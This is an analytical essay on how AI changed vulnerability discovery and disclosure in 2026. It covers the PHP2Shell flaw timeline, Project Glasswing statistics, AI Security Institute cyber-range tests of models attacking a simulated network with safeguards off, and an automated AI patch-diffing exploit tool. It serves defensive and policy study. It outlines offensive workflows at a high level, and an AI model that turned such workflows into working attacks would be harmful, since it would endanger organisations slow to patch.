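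Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares the flaws that AI finds with other flaws. It covers the first eight months of 2026, when the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month rose from about 5,000 to more than 10,000. Mascellino (2026) gives the main figures in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*.

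| | Probably found by AI | Other vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Lets an attacker run commands from a distance | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |

Flaws that AI found were thus about twice as likely to give an attacker control of a machine. But the figures leave only about 3% in each column for flaws above medium risk, so the most dangerous flaws were not a visibly larger share of what AI found. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that high-risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August but still made up about 3% of the total.

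Google thinks the differences largely reflect what researchers ask AI to examine. Researchers tend to use agents on critical systems, where any flaw is likely to be serious. Public records also omit AI's role in many cases, so some discoveries it contributed to are counted as made without it.

A more basic limitation is that the study sorts flaws by what an attacker can do with them, not by whether they are new, and a type of mistake known since the 1990s can have the same effect as an entirely new one. In one of Google's examples, an agent from the company Hacktron AI, working on its own, found a flaw in BeyondTrust software that let an attacker run commands without logging in. The flaw was serious enough that attackers were using it within four days of its disclosure, but it was a command injection, a long-known type of flaw closely related to SQL injection.

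Attackers do not seem especially likely to exploit vulnerabilities found with AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 such vulnerabilities and found that attackers had used 14 of them. That is 1.3%, about the same as for vulnerabilities in general.

### What kinds of flaw AI has found for attackers

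In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had for the first time found attackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed using AI. Several criminal groups planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit targeted a popular open-source program for managing computers through a web page. It bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but the attackers would still have needed a valid password.

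Google based its judgement on the style of the exploit, which contained long, textbook-style explanatory comments, neatly formatted help menus, and a made-up severity score. This is good evidence that an AI wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that an AI also found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google nevertheless has high confidence that AI helped with both. It does not think the attackers used its own model, Gemini.

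The flaw was a logic error. A developer had assumed certain cases were safe to trust and written an exception for them, which defeated the purpose of the second check. A fuzzer would probably never have found it, because the flaw doesn't cause a crash. A language model can read the code, infer what the developer intended and detect that one part contradicts another.

A bypass of this sort is still an instance of a known class, on the bottom rung of the ladder, but machines have only recently become able to search for such flaws. Many new attack classes probably begin with a false assumption in a design, so an AI that is good at spotting where a system contradicts its designer's intent has some of the skill needed to discover them. However, Google finds that leading models still struggle with the complicated rules that large organisations use to decide who may do what.

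As far as Google can tell, the criminals never carried out their plan. Google told the developers about the flaw, and they patched it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the attackers' own mistakes would probably have interfered anyway. The attackers had discovered the flaw first, but defenders appear to have fixed it before it was exploited, much as they did with the SQLite flaw that Google's Big Sleep found in 2025.

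Figures for the following months show more attacks but few signs of originality. According to Mascellino, the number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026. Most of the increase came from flaws that the makers had already disclosed. Zero-days rose from eight to 11 a month, although there were 22 in August alone. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study patches and demonstrations, which is easier than looking for unknown flaws.

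Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came to a similar view in November. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, expected an unprecedented rise in incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He warned that attackers could now find and use old, neglected weaknesses on an enormous scale. Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. AI had made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were "new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

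The NCSC is in a good position to know what ordinary criminals are doing, so its report is strong evidence that old weaknesses were the main danger in 2026, but much weaker evidence about what AI can invent. The attackers it describes combined publicly available hacking tools with cheap open models, or with access to better models bought from illegal resellers. A spy agency with a new class of attack and a better model would have tried hard to keep its attacks out of the NCSC's records.

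### Breaking into a network with no planted flaws

Controlled tests can show what AI can do when there is no easy way in. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted flaws. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

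The models found routes that the institute had not built in, and its researchers concluded that both had done original security research. In April, the institute had reported that a model had completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time, but eight months later that test was no longer difficult.

Some of the conditions helped the models. OpenAI's misuse safeguards were switched off, nobody defended the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. These conditions don't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed and its successors succeeded.

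But "original" can refer to any rung of the ladder. A model that finds an unknown flaw in a program and combines it with three known weaknesses has done original research, even if the flaw is an ordinary memory error. OpenAI draws a similar distinction in its rules, under which it rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can produce working zero-day exploits for many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new strategies against such targets when given only a general goal. A model could meet either condition without discovering a new attack class. The institute believes its results support this rating for both models.

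The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on tasks that involved finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 63% of its attempts at easy tasks, 30% at medium ones and 39% at hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 14% to 17% at each level. Neither model solved any of the tasks that Irregular rated "Elite".

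GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168, which is less than many companies pay for a day of a human tester's time. A company that can use the model can therefore afford to attack a copy of its own network repeatedly, and can deliberately give the model extra access to see how much damage an intruder could do. Repairing what the model finds may not be as cheap.

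## Turning an early discovery into protection

A company that finds a flaw first has gained only time, and in the race model a slow repair can use up all of it. People still have to check that the flaw is real, report it to the right people, write a fix, release it and persuade everyone to install it. In 2026 a flaw in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, went through all these stages, and PHP's developers described much of what happened.

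### One flaw from discovery to installation

PHP limits how much memory each visitor's request can use. If a request reached that limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this to run commands on the server without logging in. The flaw was a form of memory corruption, which is an old attack class. A related flaw let one request use memory left over from another, and the pair became known as PHP2Shell.

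The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed the first signs of the problem in 2024 while fixing something else. The security team suspected that attackers might be able to exploit it, but nobody had a working attack. Every fix the team considered had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or giving attackers a new way to crash servers. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

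The argument ended with an AI-assisted audit that the security firm Calif began on 30 July 2026 as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the programme gives open-source projects access to hacking models that OpenAI otherwise restricts. Twelve days after starting the audit, Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying mistake that day.

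| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the first signs of the flaw |
| 30 July 2026 | Calif begins its audit |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the flaw |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October | Details leak |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fix |
| 26 October | CISA confirms that attackers are exploiting both flaws |

OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). A person had come across the main flaw two years earlier, though OpenAI's claim may still be true of the attack. The audit added proof of how dangerous the flaw was, and the foundation's security staff then made it their top priority.

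The repair still took 71 days, about six times as long as Calif's search, partly because people have to check what AI reports. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a team member reads every report and tries to reproduce it before giving a verdict. Between the start of July and the release in October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

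The mistake could also occur in many parts of PHP's code. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, who worked on the fix, said the developers had to find every place it occurred, because missing one would have meant another emergency release. They could drop everything else only because the foundation pays them full time.

The PHP team then had to get the fix to users. The project publishes source code, but most people install a version packaged by someone else, such as Debian or Red Hat, and other companies build their own packages on top of those. The team gave packagers the fix in advance and helped prepare fixes for old versions it no longer supports. OpenAI and Wiz, another security company that had reported ways to exploit the flaw, contacted large hosting companies that the team did not know how to reach.

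Installing the fixes depended on millions of people whom nobody could contact. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that PHP had stopped updating. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. PHP is also built into other companies' products, including some from Cisco and Oracle, so an organisation may run it without knowing.

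### How long the head start lasts

Anthropic gave defenders a head start in April 2026 by restricting Claude Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing participants. Carlini and colleagues expected models like it to eventually help defenders more than attackers, as fuzzers had. But they thought attackers might benefit more at first if laboratories released such models carelessly. They wanted defenders to begin repairing the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

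Laboratories have since made restricted access routine. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, presents a single model under two names. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while cybersecurity organisations can apply to use Mythos. The public does not have to wait for the new model, but vetted defenders can do more with it.

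Safeguards hold attackers back only until attackers get around them or find a comparable model elsewhere. Open-weight models set a firmer limit on this delay, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the leading models in cyber capabilities by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

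If an open-weight model catches up with a new model in six months, defenders have little time to repair the world's software. Anthropic gives a software maker up to 90 days after a report, plus another 45, before it publishes the details. If defenders report a flaw on the day they get the new model and the maker uses all 135 days, the fix comes out about seven weeks before the open-weight model catches up. If they take two months to find the flaw, the fix comes out too late. PHP was faster, releasing its fix 83 days after the audit began. Had the audit begun on the day the model became available, users would have had about 100 days to install the fix before an open-weight model caught up.

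Each new model gives defenders another head start. If their models stay six months ahead of the attackers' and they always protect systems within six months of a discovery, attackers will mostly find flaws they can no longer exploit. If protection takes eight months, attackers will always have about two months' worth of the defenders' discoveries to exploit.

Epoch AI's figure is probably an upper estimate of the real head start against capable criminals, because some of them already use closed models and a weaker model can find some of the same flaws. The figure also describes general hacking skill, not how long an open-weight model would need to find an attack class that a better model had discovered. That might take one lucky run or several more generations of models.

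### What became of 23,000 findings

Project Glasswing is the largest test so far of how quickly defenders can use a head start. Anthropic said in May that Claude had produced 23,019 findings, and it opened a public list to record what became of them. The security company VulnCheck later checked that list, and The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) gives the company's figures through the end of July.

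| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings announced by Anthropic | 23,019 |
| Entries on the public list | 1,611 |
| Published vulnerability records | 126 |
| Flaws with a confirmed attack | 1 |

Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's report, concluded that people had overstated the effect of AI discovery. Attackers were no more likely to exploit vulnerabilities found by AI than others. The number of published vulnerabilities rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but the number known to have been exploited rose only 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 within a month of publication, hardly more than in 2024 or 2025.

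Many of the newly recorded vulnerabilities also came from makers searching their own products. In July 2026, Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities, up from 309 a year earlier, and Microsoft fixed a record 622, an increase it credited to AI. Garrity thinks that giving defenders the best models is more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find the flaws first.

The same figures can also support a much more worrying conclusion. The 126 published records are about half of one percent of the findings. Anthropic's list had not grown since it opened, and more than 150 findings had passed Anthropic's own disclosure deadline without a public update. If most of the unpublished findings are real and still unrepaired, anyone with a similar model can find them again. VulnCheck's count of attacks could not reveal this danger, because it matches attacks to published records. An attack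 using an unpublished finding would look like an ordinary zero-day, if anyone noticed it.

The single confirmed attack is weak evidence for either conclusion, because at the usual rate of 1.4%, attackers would have exploited fewer than two of the 126 recorded vulnerabilities. The number of published records is also a poor measure of repairs. Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes alone are more than twice the number of records, and some of the 23,019 findings are presumably duplicates, false alarms or too minor to deserve a record.

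A shortage of people to check findings probably explains part of the gap. Anthropic paid outside specialists to examine each serious report before sending it to the maker. They gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the first 198 reports they reviewed. Carlini and colleagues said they might eventually have to relax this check. Makers would then get reports sooner, but a project like PHP would have to do more of the checking itself.

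VulnCheck's report also came early. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) points out that Glasswing began only in April and comparable programmes from Microsoft and OpenAI began in May, so none ran for the full six months. Evidence of an attack also often appears long after the flaw becomes public.

Newer figures are less reassuring about attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group measured a rise in exploited vulnerabilities up to the end of August, mostly from flaws that makers had already disclosed. VulnCheck itself found that attackers were getting faster. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the first confirmed attack on half of the exploited flaws came within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 days the year before, and that attackers had exploited about 23% on or before the day of disclosure.

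These results are compatible with Garrity's. Attackers do not seem especially interested in flaws that AI found, but they are attacking published flaws sooner and more often. The most urgent problem is therefore the last stage, when a fix exists but people have not installed it.

### Organisations that cannot keep up

CISA now recommends patching within three days if attackers are already exploiting a flaw that is exposed to the internet or could do great harm. A bank with a large security team may manage that. In *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026), Justin Timothy of GuidePoint Security said that the biggest organisations patch at once, while small and medium-sized businesses without a security budget would suffer most from the PHP flaws.

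Better AI for finding flaws does little for such a business. A model could give its only technician a list of 500 weaknesses, but the technician would still have to test each update, find a time when the system can be offline and fix whatever stops working. The list might even help attackers if they got hold of it. Microsoft improved its products with 622 fixes in a single month, but its customers still had to install them.

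Until they can patch, organisations can take their websites offline, as companies and governments did with hundreds of sites on the day PHP released its fix. To keep a site running, they can instead put a web application firewall in front of it, which blocks requests that resemble a known attack. PHP's developers told firewall companies such as Cloudflare about the flaw in advance so that they could prepare rules. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the company's firewall rule was ready 3 hours and 47 minutes before the fix.

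CrowdSec sells this kind of protection and has an interest in praising it, but the approach suits organisations with few staff, because one specialist company can protect thousands of customers without waiting for any of them to act. Hosting companies that update their customers' websites provide the same advantage. Neither helps against an attack class that nobody has discovered, because the people who write the rules have to know what an attack looks like. Once the class is known, a firewall rule may cut the fix time for a small business from months to hours.

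### How a repair gives the flaw away

Each stage of a repair involves telling more people about the flaw, and finding a flaw now takes very little information. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, found that his AI agents could locate an unpublished vulnerability when told only roughly what it was about. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as writing that he could have exploited it well before the public fix.

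A rumour helps an attacker by narrowing down where the AI has to look. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, spread across different files, and cost $20,000. If a rumour had pointed to the right 2% of those files, an attacker would have needed about 20 runs, costing $400. The attacker would also have reason to keep going if the first 20 runs failed, because they could be confident that there was something to find.

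This is a serious problem for embargoes, in which everyone who knows of a flaw agrees to keep it secret until a set date. Simon Willison commented that discovery at this speed seems incompatible with the way open-source projects use embargoes. According to one of Schneier's readers, Madhavapeddy wants projects to develop security fixes in private, release updates continuously and rely more on firewall rules. The same reader says Madhavapeddy asked for access to Project Glasswing because small teams like his lacked the best models. Some developers whose code other people depend on therefore did not have the head start.

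#### The PHP leak

The PHP embargo held for ten weeks and then failed with two days left. On the afternoon of 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies kept spreading after Calif deleted it. PHP brought the release forward by a day but could not publish immediately because packagers were still preparing the fix.

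The next morning Chainguard, one of the companies that had received the fix early, released it to its customers more than six hours before everyone else. Attackers could now compare Chainguard's new version with the old one while other users had nothing to install. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of working exploits justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, disagrees and thinks those reports are unconvincing.

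Whether Lorenc was right depends largely on what attackers already knew. If they had a working exploit, waiting six hours would have left Chainguard's customers exposed without any benefit, but if they did not, Chainguard gave them a useful clue. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempt to 17 October, which suggests earlier knowledge. But that attempt comes from Amazon's records, and *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amazon could not tell whether it would have worked on a real system.

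The leak did less damage than many people feared. In the five days from 21 October, CrowdSec saw attempts from 1,187 internet addresses. Half of those addresses sent only one request, although the known attacks needed several. No public exploit worked reliably against a standard installation. One group of machines accounted for much of the activity on the second day, and most of them had recently been attacking an unrelated flaw, so somebody had pointed existing equipment at a new target. By 26 October, when CISA confirmed real attacks, a researcher's decoy servers had recorded successful break-ins, but there was still no sign of mass attacks.

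The PHP flaws were hard to exploit, and leaking an easier flaw might have done much more harm. The leak also helped some defenders, because CrowdSec used the details to write its firewall rule.

#### Patches as instructions for attackers

Attackers no longer need a leak to learn about a vulnerability if they can analyze the patch quickly enough. Security specialists have long compared programs before and after an update to find the flaw it fixed, but this used to take skill and time. Riley describes exploit_agent, a program Google found on a server that its operator had left exposed. It monitored popular web applications for security updates, used several AI models to compare the old and new code, wrote an exploit for the likely flaw and ran it automatically. The server also held data stolen from victims, so this was more than an experiment.

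Two months earlier Google had said it knew of no fully automatic attacks of this kind on real targets. Two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, show how little time defenders now have after a disclosure. Attackers had already used the flaws as zero-days in late August. Within a day of disclosure, researchers working for defenders had used language models to write their own working exploits. Four days after disclosure, another group of attackers, probably using AI-written exploits, began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations.

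A patch for a single flaw endangers people who are slow to install it. The first patch for a new attack class also endangers users of other products, because attackers can learn from it a faulty assumption that those products may share and their makers may not yet know about. In 2018, outsiders guessed part of the truth about Meltdown from unexplained changes to Linux before the official announcement. An AI that reads every public code change could make a similar guess within hours, then test it on every other product it can obtain.

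A company could also have its own AI read other makers' patches and check whether its products depend on the same assumption as the patched ones. The company would start at the same moment as the attackers, but after finding the flaw it would still have to write, test and distribute a repair, while an attacker could attack immediately.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some discoveries leave defenders nothing to patch. RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature, relies on a number that the key's owner makes by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone who works out the primes can forge the owner's signature or read messages meant for the owner. In a 1024-bit key, the number has about 309 digits.

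In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA after only weeks of research. According to Digg's summary, *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*, one bypasses older protections on digital signatures and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. Organisations have to replace short keys, which means finding every place that uses one, creating a longer key and making sure that everything that trusted the old key trusts the new one. Some devices have built-in keys and may need replacing themselves. Replacing a key also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded and can now decrypt.

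The remedy in this case is well known: longer keys have been available for decades, and American standards stopped allowing 1024-bit keys for new government signatures after 2013. The announcement therefore mainly endangered people who had ignored years of advice, and it gave them a strong new reason to follow it. Some of them probably do not know they are at risk, because even careful companies can overlook an old service, as Flame's forged signature showed.

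The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported to the US government are harder to judge because the companies have not released the details. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their research into cryptography and to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. On 5 December the companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. In it they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

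There is a reasonable case for caution. If a weakness affected encryption that everybody uses, replacing that encryption could take years, and anyone who learned of the weakness could exploit it in the meantime. Each new discovery would be another secret to protect, in a year when a rumour was enough to reveal a flaw. The joint statement is also a kind of rumour, although it does not point to any particular method of encryption.

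The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She wants careful disclosure, but she thinks no one can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The race model supports her argument because a pause slows only the companies that agree to it. A long fix time also strengthens her argument. If replacing an encryption method takes five years, defenders need to learn of its weakness at least five years before attackers do.

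The NSA also has two conflicting jobs: protecting American communications and breaking into foreign ones. A secret weakness could be useful to the agency until someone else finds it. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for at least 14 years, but with AI widely available, a similar secret would probably not last nearly as long. Epoch AI's gap of six to seven months concerns hacking rather than mathematics, so it isn't a direct estimate, but a gap of decades would be surprising.

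The companies have compromised by continuing to search while keeping the details private. This lets them warn the organisations that maintain important encryption systems, but it protects everyone else only if those organisations can replace whatever is weak. They will eventually have to tell the public why it should pay for the change.

### When to publish a new attack class

Someone who discovers a flaw in one product can tell its maker privately and wait for a fix, but someone who discovers a new attack class may need to warn thousands of makers, which can't be done in private. The discoverers of SQL injection, for example, could not have written to every programmer who would build a website with a database. Publication is the only warning many of the people at risk will ever get, but it also informs attackers.

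The benefit of delaying publication depends on how many systems can be protected in the meantime. Suppose a new attack class affects 1,000 systems, and each takes three months to protect once its maker or owner learns of the class. The discoverer can privately warn the makers of 200, but the owners of the other 800 will learn of the class only when it is published. Publishing at once exposes all 1,000 to attack for three months, a total of 3,000 system-months. Waiting three months lets the makers protect the 200 first, which avoids 600 system-months of exposure. The other 800 are exposed for three months after publication in either case.

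Waiting does harm if attackers find the class on their own in the meantime, because they can then attack all 1,000 systems while most owners suspect nothing. The risk of waiting depends on how quickly attackers would find it.

| Average time attackers need to find the class | Extra exposure from waiting (system-months) | Exposure saved by waiting (system-months) |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 180 | 600 |
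| Six and a half months | about 600 | 600 |
| One month | 2,050 | 600 |

With these numbers, the discoverer should wait if attackers would need more than about six and a half months on average, and otherwise publish. If private warnings could reach the makers of 800 systems instead of 200, waiting would save 2,400 system-months and would be worthwhile even if attackers needed only a month. Spectre was close to this situation, because a few companies make most of the world's processors and operating systems. For SQL injection, private warnings could have reached the makers of only a small share of the vulnerable systems.

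Warning more makers also makes a leak more likely. If each party to an embargo has a 1% chance of leaking the secret in any month, ten parties have a 26% chance of a leak within three months, and 50 parties have a 78% chance. The PHP embargo included packagers, hosting companies, firewall makers and several security firms, and it lasted almost until its planned end. An embargo for a whole attack class would usually have to include many more parties.

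The calculation also assumes that publication helps defenders only by telling them to start work, but its effect depends heavily on whether they can do anything useful. Early publication protects people who act on it when a remedy is ready and anyone can apply it, such as checking a number before using it or switching to HTTP/2. If there is no remedy, as with a weakness in a cipher that nobody knows how to replace, publication mostly informs attackers, unless owners can at least disconnect the system or stop sending secrets through it.

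Sometimes a discoverer can publish the remedy before disclosing the attack, much as IBM did with DES. Makers can recommend a safer design for general reasons, which protects the people who adopt it before they know what the danger was. This works less well than it used to, because attackers can use AI to investigate why somebody is suddenly recommending a change. Advice that makers give routinely, for many reasons at once, reveals much less than an urgent warning about one component.

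Researchers also publish partly to get credit, but they can get it without revealing the attack. Carlini and colleagues published hashes of documents describing flaws they could not yet discuss. Nobody can recover a document from its hash, but once the makers have fixed the flaw, the researchers can release the document and anyone can check that it matches the hash. A researcher who discovered a new attack class could use this method to prove they had found it first while still waiting for the repairs.

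Even so, long embargoes are becoming harder to justify. Processor makers had seven months to prepare for Spectre. If attackers needed six and a half months on average to find the same attack class, they would have about a 66% chance of finding it before a seven-month embargo ended. Publishing sooner would shorten the time they could use it secretly, but processor makers would then have to announce a flaw they had no fix for.
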